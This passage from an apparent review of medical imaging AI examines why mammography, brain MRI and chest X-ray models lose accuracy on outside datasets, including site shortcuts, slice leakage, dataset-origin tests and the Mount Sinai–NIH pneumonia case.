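| DINOv3 | Everyday images | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | Everyday images, then EMBED mammograms | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
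| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |

Across all 15 networks, the average AUC was 0.092 lower on external archives for both BI-RADS and density. Further pretraining on EMBED made DINOv3 worse at two of the three tasks, so pretraining on mammograms from a single source does not reliably fix this drop. Mammo-FM, which was trained on data from several hospitals, outperformed MaMA on BI-RADS, but its lead came mainly from two unusual archives, the scanned film in CBIS-DDSM and an Egyptian set of contrast-enhanced mammograms.

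For cancer, the average external AUC was 0.017 higher than the internal one, but the two figures are hard to compare. The internal test included only 44 examinations with cancer, and the external archives define cancer differently. For VinDr-Mammo, Nguyen and colleagues counted BI-RADS category 5 as cancer and categories 1 and 2 as no cancer, which excludes the uncertain cases in between. Labels in other archives can be as coarse as "normal", "benign" or "abnormal". Some of the tests are also not fully external, because the pretraining data for both MaMA and Mammo-FM included EMBED images.

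The best cancer score, 0.718, is far below what the NYU system achieved on digital archives. A linear probe tests how useful a network's features are without further training, so retraining the whole network might do better. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (June 2026), Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun fully fine-tuned five networks, including Mammo-FM, on CBIS-DDSM, a small film archive. Every network's AUC still fell by 0.165 to 0.320 on Chinese, Indian and British images, and sensitivity at 95% specificity fell from 31–47% to 11–22%.

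An ordinary ResNet-50 had the highest internal AUC in that study (0.867), but two of the mammography foundation models significantly outperformed it on the Indian images. In this study too, the networks did badly on film from a different source, the British MIAS set.

### Alzheimer's models outside ADNI

The best-known external test of Alzheimer's models found much smaller losses. In *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network and a support vector machine on ADNI scans of 334 people with Alzheimer's and 520 controls. A support vector machine is an older method that finds the boundary that best separates two groups. The researchers tested both models on patients from the memory clinics of eight Dutch university hospitals.

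They also tried the classifiers on a harder task, predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. The table gives AUCs for classifiers that used grey matter maps computed from the brain scans.

| Task | Classifier | ADNI | Dutch clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's or control | Support vector machine | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| Alzheimer's or control | Convolutional network | 0.933 | 0.876 |
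| Later dementia or not | Support vector machine | 0.756 | 0.665 |
| Later dementia or not | Convolutional network | 0.742 | 0.702 |

The losses for diagnosis were 0.044 and 0.057. The losses for predicting dementia are too uncertain to interpret because only 48 people in the Dutch group developed it. The support vector machine's 95% confidence interval, 0.576 to 0.760, includes its ADNI score.

Bron and colleagues suggest that the losses were small because the Dutch study resembled ADNI. Both studies recruited at several centres, standardised their memory tests and used similar criteria for Alzheimer's. The scanners differed more, with machines from three manufacturers and a wider mix of settings in the Netherlands.

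An age difference between patients and controls may also have made the Dutch test easier. In ADNI, both groups averaged about 74. In the Dutch data, the patients averaged 73 and the controls, who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment, averaged 63. Brains shrink with age, so a classifier that partly measures shrinkage would separate the Dutch groups more easily even if it had learned nothing specific to Alzheimer's. The true drop in performance from moving to the Dutch clinics could therefore be larger than 0.05.

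A Korean study found a similar loss in the opposite direction, from one hospital to ADNI. Song, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of deep learning-based classification for Alzheimer's disease*, trained on scans of 3,957 people, all from Philips machines with the same settings. The AUC was 0.987 at the Korean hospital and 0.940 on ADNI scans from three manufacturers. They used one scan per person, so repeat scans of the same brain could not inflate the internal score. When they kept at most 25 slices per scan, to imitate the thicker slices common in everyday practice, the AUC fell to 0.940 internally and 0.875 on ADNI, and the gap between the two became somewhat larger.

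Models trained on ADNI perform almost as well on AIBL, its Australian counterpart. In *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026), several models scored between 0.913 and 0.935 on ADNI and between 0.901 and 0.918 on AIBL. The paper attributes the small drop to the archives' similar recruitment and clinical protocols.

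### From 98% to 67%, and the problem of slices

Akhavan Aghdam, Bozdag and Saeed (2025) found a far larger drop in their reproducibility study, *Machine-learning models for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using neuroimaging data*. They retrained three published designs with open code on ADNI and on OASIS, then tested each on both. The task was to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from healthy controls. The table gives the accuracy of each design, named here after its first author.

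| Design | Input | Trained and tested on ADNI | ADNI to OASIS | Trained and tested on OASIS | OASIS to ADNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Single slices | 98% | 67% | 96% | 68% |
| Mehmood | Single slices | 74% | 78% | 72% | 64% |
| Tomassini | Whole scans | 74% | 50% | 49% | 48% |

Jain's design lost about 30 percentage points in each direction. Tomassini's 50% is what guessing would achieve with groups of equal size, but it is not good evidence of a failure to transfer. The same design scored 49% on OASIS even after training there, so it had not learned to recognise Alzheimer's in OASIS scans at all. Mehmood's design did slightly better on OASIS than on ADNI, although its 74% on ADNI was well below the 98.7% its developers had reported.

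Jain's scores are what one would expect if slices from the same person were in both the training and test sets. Most test slices have two neighbours in the stack. If 80% of slices are randomly assigned to training, the chance that both neighbours are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of these test slices have at least one nearly identical neighbour in the training set, so a network can score well just by recognising a particular brain.

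Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues report an 80:20 split for this design, but it is unclear whether they kept each person's slices on the same side of the split. If they did not, the 98% was an inflated estimate of accuracy on new patients, even at ADNI's own sites, and much of the 31-point drop would come from removing that inflation. However, such leakage does not guarantee a high score. Mehmood's design also used slices and an 80:20 split.

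The same problem is more certain in *ConvNeXt–KAN* (Islam, Hossen and colleagues, October 2026), which used OASIS slices from Kaggle, a website where anyone can share data. The network sorted the slices into four stages of dementia with 94.5% accuracy. The Kaggle files do not identify patients, so the researchers could not keep each person's slices together, and they acknowledge that near-duplicates may have ended up in different sets. The "moderate dementia" class has 488 slices, but OASIS-1 includes only two people at that stage. Unless the split happened to separate those two people, the network was tested on brains it had been trained on.

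On a second Kaggle collection, accuracy fell to 61.6%. The collection's origin is unclear, and people often repost copies of well-known archives under new names, so this may not be an external test. Readers cannot tell what the 33-point fall measures without knowing the scanners, the patients or how the stages were assigned. The network also recognised every case of moderate dementia in the second collection, which would be surprising for a stage it had learned from two people. One possible explanation is that the two collections share images.

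### Why frozen brain MRI features fail on a new archive

In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (October 2026), Luu and Tuchinov tried to explain the failures as well as measure them. They collected 4,167 scans from 17 public archives. Few of these archives share disease labels, so the researchers used the MRI sequence (T1, T2 or one of two others) as the label. They trained a linear probe on frozen features from 16 archives, tested it on the seventeenth, and repeated this so that each archive was the test set once.

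The table gives balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the classes, for archives with more than one sequence.

| Network | Pretrained on | Tested within one archive | Tested on an unseen archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Nothing (random weights) | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM | Brain MRI | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| SAM-Med3D | CT and MRI of many organs | 0.93 | 0.69 |
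| 3DINO | CT, MRI and PET of many organs | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Every network did well within a single archive, so the features contained the necessary information. But the two brain-specific models did not transfer to another archive significantly better than a network with random weights.

A linear probe treats each scan's features as a point in space and separates groups of points with a flat boundary. It can fail on another archive if the groups differ in a different direction there. For example, T1 scans might lie to the right of T2 scans in archive A but above them in archive B. The groups could be equally distinct in both archives, but a boundary between left and right would not separate them in archive B. Shifting all of archive B's points by the same amount would not help, because the T1 scans would still lie above the T2 scans.

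Luu and Tuchinov measured this directly. For each archive, they took the vector from the archive's centre to the average point for each sequence, and compared it with the average vector for that sequence in the other archives. They compared the two by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.45 for 3DINO and 0.48 for SAM-Med3D, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the four simplest sets of features. The probes tended to transfer better to archives whose vectors were closer in direction to those of the other archives, with a correlation of 0.60.

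Agreement alone does not ensure good transfer. BrainIAC scored 0.46 on agreement but still transferred poorly, because its arrows were short compared with the spread of scans within each sequence.

The researchers also ruled out two simpler explanations for the networks' failures. Moving every archive's features to a common centre did not significantly change the results for sequence, so the archives' features were not merely displaced from each other. The failures also did not occur because the features revealed which archive a scan came from, since 3DINO's features were the best at both identifying the source and transferring, and none of 32 attempts to remove information about the source significantly improved transfer.

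Image preparation had a large effect. Changing how brightness was scaled lowered 3DINO's score on unseen archives from 0.72 to 0.62 and raised that of another network, MedicalNet, from 0.44 to 0.60. This gives some support to the suspicion that a mismatch in preparation caused Rafferty and Rajan's near-chance results on chest X-rays.

The MRI sequence is much more obvious than a disease and can be identified without a network. The study therefore explains one way that frozen features can fail, but does not show how much accuracy a diagnostic model would lose. Predictions of sex, a subtler property, were also poor, with a balanced accuracy between 0.51 and 0.69 on unseen archives, where guessing gives 0.50. Broad pretraining gave little or no advantage. Centring the features did improve the prediction of sex for some networks, so the cause of failure can vary with the task.

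### Autism across the ABIDE sites

ABIDE pools scans from many sites, so researchers can run a kind of external test within it. In leave-one-site-out testing, they train a model on all sites but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat until every site has been the test site. Many of these studies use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

Reported accuracy depends heavily on whether the test sites also supplied training data. In *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a model was right for 95% of 60 test subjects, but they came from sites that were also in the training set. The paper warns that this result does not show the model would work at a new site, and puts typical accuracy in strict cross-site tests at 60 to 70%. Chance alone would not explain the difference, even with only 60 subjects, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98%.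 The shared sites and the selection of subjects may both contribute.

*M2LG-DG* (2026) held out two sites for testing, New York University and the University of Utah. They were chosen by size before any model was trained, so the choice could not favor sites where the model did well. Average accuracy was 65% and AUC was 0.72, which is in the usual range for cross-site results.

Other papers report higher figures. *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (2026) reports an average of 82% across 17 held-out sites, and *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports 76% for anatomical scans under "site-aware" cross-validation. That term can mean holding out whole sites, or only giving each part of the data a similar mix of sites, which is a much easier test.

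Studies differ in what they count as a site. Seventeen institutions contributed to the first ABIDE collection, but three supplied two samples each, so some studies count 20 sites. Holding out one of an institution's two samples leaves the other in the training set.

How the sites are combined can also change the result. *PsyDrift* (2026) calculates an AUC for each of 20 sites and takes the plain average, and cautions that this is not interchangeable with an AUC for everyone pooled together. Suppose a model gives two autistic people at one site scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two controls there 0.7 and 0.6. At a second site, where all scores run lower, the autistic people get 0.5 and 0.4 and the controls 0.3 and 0.2. The AUC is 1 at each site, so the average is also 1. In the pooled data, the autistic person scores higher in only 12 of the 16 possible pairs of an autistic person and a control,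 so the AUC is 0.75. The plain average doesn't show that scores run lower at the second site, which would matter to anyone using a single threshold for both.

### How case mix and sample size affect the losses

Models that diagnose Alzheimer's show fairly small losses, of about 0.05 or less, when the two patient groups are similar and each person contributes one scan. Mammography models trained on hundreds of thousands of digital examinations can also do well on digital images from other countries. The largest losses in mammography involve small film archives or a switch between film and digital images, but losses on digital images are not always small. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the AUC for predicting malignancy fell by an average of 0.12 on two outside collections. Gabbualoy and colleagues also cite an Australian test in which an earlier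 NYU model's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.76.

Differences in case mix can produce gaps of this size even when the model works equally well in both places. AUC compares diseased cases with healthy ones, so if a share q of the healthy cases are easy and the rest are hard:

AUC = q × (AUC against easy cases) + (1 − q) × (AUC against hard cases)

Suppose a mammography model has an AUC of 0.95 for telling cancers from normal breasts and 0.80 for telling them from benign lesions. In an archive where every negative case is a benign lesion, its AUC is 0.80. In a screening programme where 95% of the negative cases are normal and the rest are benign lesions, it is 0.94. A researcher who trained the model on the screening data and tested it on the lesion archive would report a drop in AUC of 0.14. Swapping the two datasets would produce a gain of the same size.

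A gain of this kind appeared in *AdaptAD*, an Alzheimer's study published in November 2026. The study fixed its models and thresholds in advance, then tested them once on 988 people from OASIS-3. All the methods it compared did better there than on ADNI, where they had been developed. The paper attributes this to OASIS-3's many clearly normal participants and its small group with mild cognitive impairment, the hardest stage to classify. Even this unusually careful test could not show how much a change of scanner or clinic had lowered performance, because the easier cases more than offset the loss.

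Small test sets add another source of error. GMIC scored 0.84 on INbreast in the 2024 study and 0.98 in the 2025 one, which used only 31 examinations and combined five copies of the model. The second NYU system's perfect score on those 31 examinations has a confidence interval of 1.000 to 1.000, which makes the result look certain. The researchers calculated their intervals for the 2024 study by repeatedly redrawing cases from the same test set. That method always gives a zero-width interval when a model has ranked every case in the set correctly, and the interval does not account for difficult cancers that a set with 15 cancer cases did not include.

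## Whether a network can tell which archive an image came from

A network can use differences in hospitals' machines, patients or image files as a shortcut only if those differences leave a trace in the image. Researchers look for such traces with a dataset-origin test. They collect images from several archives, replace each image's diagnosis with the name of its archive, and train a classifier to predict that name. If the archives were random samples from the same pool, the classifier would do no better than chance on held-out images.

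### The game with photographs

The test began with everyday photographs. In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 research collections an image came from, a task called "Name That Dataset". *Name that manufacturer* (2020) reports that the classifier was right for 39% of the images, compared with 8% for guessing. Liu and He (2024) repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with three much larger and more varied collections from the internet. Their network was right for 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33% for guessing.

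As a control, they also split a single collection at random into pretend datasets. The network could then only memorise which dataset each image belonged to, and with more images it could not do even that. The 84.7% therefore reflected real differences between the collections.

Real differences between collections can still be trivial. In the same study, people averaged 45.4% on the task, while a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) suspected that the networks were detecting each photograph's original size. Researchers resize images before training, but shrinking a large photograph leaves different traces from enlarging a small one. To test this, they gave trained classifiers meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in one of the collections. The classifiers assigned 75 to 83% of the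 textures to that collection.

Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every photograph to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 × 224, which lowered accuracy at identifying the source from 84–87% to 68–72%. Some of that fall may come from lost detail, and the lower accuracy is still twice the chance level. They argue that the collections hardly differ in content, because grouping the photographs by content, without using the source names, matched the true sources for only 47% of images. But a linear classifier trained to identify the source from the same features reached 67%, so the features contained more information about the source than the grouping captured.

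Medical archives are open to the same objection, since their curators also released images in different sizes and formats.

### Four chest X-ray archives

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested this on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They drew 100,000 frontal images from each and gave them all the same file format, compression and dimensions. They kept all of each patient's images in the same split. Random guessing would be correct for 25% of images.

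They then made four harder versions of the task. In the first, they cropped each image to the area around the lungs and covered its top corners, where markers often appear, with black patches. In the second, they kept only the heart, the lungs and the nearby large vessels. In the third, they replaced the X-ray with another network's map of 14 anatomical structures, and in the fourth, they kept only the outlines of those structures. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over the four archives. For ResNet50, these are almost identical to the accuracies.

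| Input to the network | ResNet50 | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung area, corners covered | 99.3 | 97.8 | 95.4 |
| Heart, lungs and vessels only | 99.0 | 95.5 | 91.6 |
| Map of 14 structures | 86.6 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| Outlines only | 88.6 | 86.3 | 61.3 |

The networks could identify an image's archive without the markers in the corners. ResNet50 still scored 93.7% when Dack and Dai shrank the cropped images to 32 × 32 pixels, and 97.8% when they cut the images into patches and shuffled the patches. Shuffling every pixel, which destroys the anatomy and the texture, lowered the score to 62.5%. The flattened greys in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR may help explain why the score stayed far above chance.

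Dack and Dai conclude that texture and brightness reveal the source and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The outlines are evidence against the second claim, because they contain no texture or brightness and still gave a score of 89%. The lungs fill about 33% of the average image in PadChest and 26% in CheXpert. Most PadChest patients were standing, while many CheXpert patients were too ill to stand, so the outlines may partly reveal posture and illness. Squeezing images of different proportions into a square also changes the shape of the chest.

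Resizing may have left other traces. Dack and Dai used a copy of PadChest that another project had converted, and its images were smaller than those from the other archives. PadChest had the highest average score in all four versions of the task. But fine traces of resizing would probably not survive a reduction to 32 × 32 pixels.

The bigger limitation is that they did not match the archives for age, illness or beam direction, so their test shows that the four archives differ, but not how much of the difference comes from the hospitals' equipment. The same caution applies to the other groups that identified the source of medical images, including Rafferty and Rajan for these four archives, Zech and colleagues for Mount Sinai and NIH, and Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues for mammograms.

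### Brain scans from matched volunteers

Suppose 30% of the people in archive A are under 40 and nobody in archive B is. A classifier that recognised young brains could assign those scans to A and all others to B. If each archive supplied half the scans, it would be right for 65% of them without learning anything about the scanners.

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, removed this explanation by matching 296 people from Cam-CAN with 296 from UK Biobank for age and sex. Both studies had scanned healthy volunteers on 3 T Siemens machines with very similar settings, so this should have been close to a best case for pooling data.

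The researchers applied standard processing to the scans, removing the skull, evening out the brightness across each scan, aligning every brain to a template and putting the grey levels on a common scale. The remaining differences were not obvious to the eye, but a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, identified the correct study for 97.0% of scans. Accuracy rose to 98.8% when the researchers also stretched each brain to the size of the template.

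A classifier could also identify the source from grey matter maps, which show where the tissue is instead of how bright it looked, with 80% to 97% accuracy. For one program, accuracy was much higher after more elaborate alignment. Glocker and colleagues suggest that the software leaves traces when it calculates new pixel values, which resembles the resizing problem in photographs. Matching the volunteers for age and sex rules out the two most obvious differences between them, but not every difference.

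The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier to predict a person's sex and varied how sex was related to the source. The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without the step that stretches brains to a common size. Brain size is a useful clue because men's brains are larger on average.

| Training and test data | Brain size kept | Brain size removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cam-CAN only | 81.4 | 77.7 |
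| UK Biobank only | 84.5 | 81.1 |
| Both, sexes balanced in each | 82.6 | 79.7 |
| Both, sexes split 80:20 in one and 20:80 in the other | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| Women from Cam-CAN, men from UK Biobank | 94.6 | 99.0 |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4 | 73.7 |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0 | 62.2 |

When all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, the classifier could score well by recognising the scanner. Removing brain size made it harder to tell women from men by anatomy and lowered accuracy in all the other rows of the table, but with this split it raised accuracy to 99.0%. Even the partial imbalance added about five points to the score once brain size was removed. An internal test would not have revealed this inflation.

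In each of the last two rows, all the training scans came from one scanner, so the classifier could not have used the scanner as a shortcut for sex. Without brain size, the classifier trained on UK Biobank still scored 15.5 points lower on Cam-CAN than one trained on Cam-CAN. The volunteers were matched, so the most likely cause is a difference in the images.

Networks can also easily tell sites apart in larger collections. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained a network on 1,880 brain scans from 41 sites, gathered for research on Parkinson's disease. It identified the correct site for 85% of scans, and still did so after the researchers adjusted the grey levels of every scan to match a reference. Accuracy was 54% with maps of how much each part of a brain has to expand or shrink to fit a template,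 which contain no grey levels from the original scan. As a control, the researchers randomly assigned the scans to ten artificial sites, and accuracy fell to about 10%, the chance level.

The network identified the site for 93% of healthy people and 75% of people with Parkinson's, and disease status contributed significantly to its accuracy. Site and diagnosis were therefore related in this collection, so a diagnostic network could use site as a shortcut.

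Scans from different phases of the same archive can also differ recognisably. In *Name that manufacturer*, a classifier had to distinguish between scans from AIBL and from each of three phases of ADNI. It was right for 66% of scans, compared with 25% for guessing.

### What foundation models retain

Linear probes can also test whether a foundation model's features contain the source of an image. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran such a test on 20,000 chest X-rays from ReXGradient-160K, which covers 79 American sites.

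| Target | Classes | Accuracy | Always guessing the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the machine | 15 | 0.857 | 0.319 |
| Institution | 37 | 0.466 | 0.203 |

The baseline in the last column matters because a few makers and institutions supplied many of the images. The probe achieved 79% of the possible improvement over that baseline for the maker, (0.857 − 0.319) ÷ (1 − 0.319), and 33% for the institution. The maker was much easier to identify, perhaps because each maker processes its images in its own way and many hospitals use the same machines.

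It would be natural to conclude that the foundation models had learned to represent the maker during pretraining. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shows why that does not follow. He probed three copies of one network design on scans from six ABIDE sites. One copy had been pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans from UK Biobank and another on CT scans, while the third had random weights and no training at all. Rahbar corrected the scores for chance with this formula, where K is the number of sites:

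corrected score = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

At the deepest layer, the corrected score for site was 0.95 for the brain model, 0.93 for the CT model and 0.96 for the untrained one. On six other sites, from the second ABIDE collection, the scores were 0.87, 0.79 and 0.88.

He then shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 points, or 1,728 numbers, and trained a classifier directly on those numbers, without the network. It scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex. The scans themselves therefore contain information about site, in a form so coarse that almost any network would preserve it.

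Site also remained easy to predict after Rahbar adjusted the features for age, sex and diagnosis, and the score kept at least 95% of its value. But he did not remove the skull or align the heads, so head shape and position may have provided much of the signal. The scores therefore do not directly measure how scanners change the appearance of brain tissue. Glocker and colleagues' results show that more thorough processing would not necessarily have hidden the site.

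Pretraining can add information about the source in some models. Luu and Tuchinov used probes to identify which of 17 brain archives an image came from, a task where guessing gives 0.06. Features from 3DINO, the broadly pretrained model, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for the same design with random weights. But an untrained network of another design reached 0.94, and 26 simple image statistics gave 0.92. Some of these archives contain only one type of scan or one disease, which makes the task easier.

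A probe result is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Rahbar recommends also running every probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw image. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared their maker and institution scores with the score from always guessing the most common class. This baseline is useful, but it cannot show whether pretraining contributed anything.

### Probes as a test of harmonisation

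Harmonisation means processing images or features so that data from different scanners or sites look alike. Researchers often test it by training a site classifier on the original scans and applying it unchanged to the processed ones. They take a fall in accuracy as a sign that the processing removed the site differences.

In October 2026, Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues audited this practice on ABIDE in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*. They used seven methods to make scans from 16 sites look like scans from New York University, the largest site, and tested the results with several kinds of classifier.

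The outcome depended heavily on the random seed used to train the classifier. Five classifiers that differed only in their seeds all did well on the original scans, but their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.59 on scans processed with CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another. Testing with only one of them could have suggested either that CycleGAN had removed most of the site differences or that it had not.

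The classifier could score low without harmonisation. When the researchers blurred the original scans, which moved their grey levels further from those of New York University's scans, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.07. The classifier failed because the blurred scans were unlike those it was trained on, and it assigned almost all of them to Yale. A classifier that gives the same answer for all 16 sites is right for every scan from one site and none from the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 1/16, or 0.06.

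The most informative check was to train a new classifier on the processed scans. For a harmonisation method called HACA3, the original type of classifier scored 0.25 and the new one 0.75. A classifier that used only the distribution of grey levels in the processed scans scored 0.71, so that distribution still contained a good deal of information about the site.

But a high score after retraining does not prove that harmonisation failed. Empty outlines of the head gave scores of 0.73 to 0.86 on the original scans. Sites scan different people and position them differently, and a method that erased all these differences might also erase anatomy that matters for diagnosis. Islam and colleagues recommend reporting results from several fully trained classifiers, including some trained on the processed scans, along with controls for head shape and a separate measure of how close the images have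 moved to the target site. Their test set had only 90 people, and they wrote most of the harmonisation programs themselves without tuning them, so the audit is better evidence about the scoring method than about which program works best.

### From recognising the source to using it

The source of an image can inflate a diagnostic score only if the source can be identified from the image, the source predicts the diagnosis in the training data, and the network relies on that relationship. A dataset-origin test examines only the first condition.

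Glocker and colleagues' balanced pool shows how much the second condition matters. The source was recognisable in at least 97% of those scans, but accuracy in predicting sex was 82.6%, between the 81.4% and 84.5% for the two studies separately. Recognising the scanner gave the classifier no advantage because the scanner was unrelated to the person's sex.

Probing a diagnostic network's internal features comes closer to testing the third condition, but does not settle whether it holds. Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, asked whether a disease classifier might be "a secret site classifier", and were able to identify the scanner type from the features of a network trained to detect Parkinson's. Untrained networks also preserve such information, so it may pass through a network without affecting the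 diagnosis.

Another approach is to calculate how accurately a model could diagnose people from the source alone. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* describes a model that received only the name of each person's site. Oregon, for example, supplied 6 people with ADHD and 28 controls, so labeling everyone there a control would be correct 82% of the time.

| Collection | Accuracy from site name alone | Accuracy from MRI |
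|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 66.0% | 67.4% |
| Autism (ABIDE) | 55.0% | 64.3% |

The paper describes the MRI results as much higher in both cases, but for ADHD the difference is only 1.4 percentage points. The MRI model could have got nearly all of its accuracy by recognising sites, or it could have reached a similar figure by detecting real signs of ADHD. We can't tell which from the two overall scores. A test set with as many patients as controls from each site could settle this, because a model that relied only on the site would be right just half the time.

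## Experiments in which the hospital predicts the disease

A person's site was only a modest clue to autism or ADHD. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied a case in which the hospital was a much stronger clue to the disease. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images were positive for pneumonia, with the NIH archive, where 1.2% were. A network could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well by recognising the hospital, without using the lungs. The researchers measured how much this raised the network's score, then varied the disease rates to check whether the difference between hospitals was the cause.

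### Pneumonia at two hospitals

They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested all three on held-out patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana set. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
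| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images. On the same images split by hospital, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, about what the single-hospital networks achieved on images from their own hospitals. Training on both hardly changed how well the network detected pneumonia within either hospital.

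In Indiana, this network scored 0.815, slightly better than at either of the hospitals that supplied its training images. The pooled score of 0.931 was too high, rather than the Indiana score being unusually low, although the paper treats the difference as a failure to generalise. The network also did better in Indiana than the two networks that were each trained on images from one hospital, so pooling may have helped. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.745–0.885 for the pooled network and 0.674–0.838 for the Mount Sinai one).

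In a clinic, the difference would show up as more false alarms. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose a threshold at which the network detected about 95% of pneumonia cases. At these thresholds, it incorrectly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled images and 77% in the Indiana images.

The single-hospital networks lost 0.055 and 0.085 when the researchers tested them on each other's hospital. Their smaller losses in Indiana could be due to chance.

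### Why the hospital alone scores 0.861

After reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.861. The paper's other test results imply roughly these numbers of images:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 3,000 | 5,390 |
| NIH | 260 | 21,800 |
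| Total | 3,260 | 27,190 |

The trivial model gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. Let p be the share of positive images that come from Mount Sinai, which is 3,000/3,260, or 0.920. Let n be the share of negative images that come from there, which is 5,390/27,190, or 0.198. A random pair of one positive and one negative image can then turn out in three ways:

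- The positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH, so the model ranks them correctly. The probability is p(1 − n), or 73.8%.
- Both images are from the same hospital, so they tie. The probability is 24.6%.
- The positive image is from the NIH and the negative one from Mount Sinai, so the model ranks them wrongly. The probability is (1 − p)n, or 1.6%.

Ties count as half, and the sum simplifies to:

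AUC = ½ × (1 + p − n) = ½ × (1 + 0.920 − 0.198) = 0.861

The same breakdown explains the real network's score of 0.931. The network ranked about 79% of same-hospital pairs correctly. To reach 0.931 overall, it must also have correctly ranked about 98% or more of the pairs in the first group, which makes up almost three-quarters of the total.

This is what one would expect from a network that made full use of the difference in disease rates between the hospitals. Suppose the scores within each hospital follow bell curves, with AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733, and the network raises every Mount Sinai score by exactly as much as the higher disease rate there justifies. The pooled AUC would then be 0.93.

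A calibrated model should give Mount Sinai images higher scores on average, because they were more likely to have a pneumonia label. But a doctor at Mount Sinai sees only Mount Sinai patients, and raising all their scores does not help to identify the ones with pneumonia.

A pooled test can also inflate the AUC of a network that had no chance to learn the difference between the hospitals. The network trained only at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.862 on the pooled images, higher than at either hospital alone, so it must have tended to give NIH images lower scores. Mount Sinai's patients were older, and about 80% of its images with a recorded machine type came from portable machines, so a pneumonia network might give Mount Sinai images higher scores wherever it was trained.

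### Recognising the hospital and the department

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient were a strong clue, but not the only one. The researchers divided each NIH image into a grid of 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The regions are not fully independent, because the network's features for each one also depend on the surrounding area.

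Another network identified whether each of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and made no errors on 6,254 test images. When the researchers looked at the images, they found that the two departments used machines from different makers and that the hospital's system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so department was a possible shortcut within a single hospital. But it would have helped very little. With these rates and 93% of the images coming from the wards, the formula gives an AUC of 0.51 for sorting by department alone.

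### Changing the disease rates on purpose

Mount Sinai and the NIH differ in much more than their pneumonia rates. To isolate the effect of the rates, Zech and colleagues assembled five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every cohort, and equal shares of men and women, but the rate at each hospital varied between cohorts. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients from the same cohort and on the Indiana images. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each cohort's disease rates.

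| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC | AUC from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
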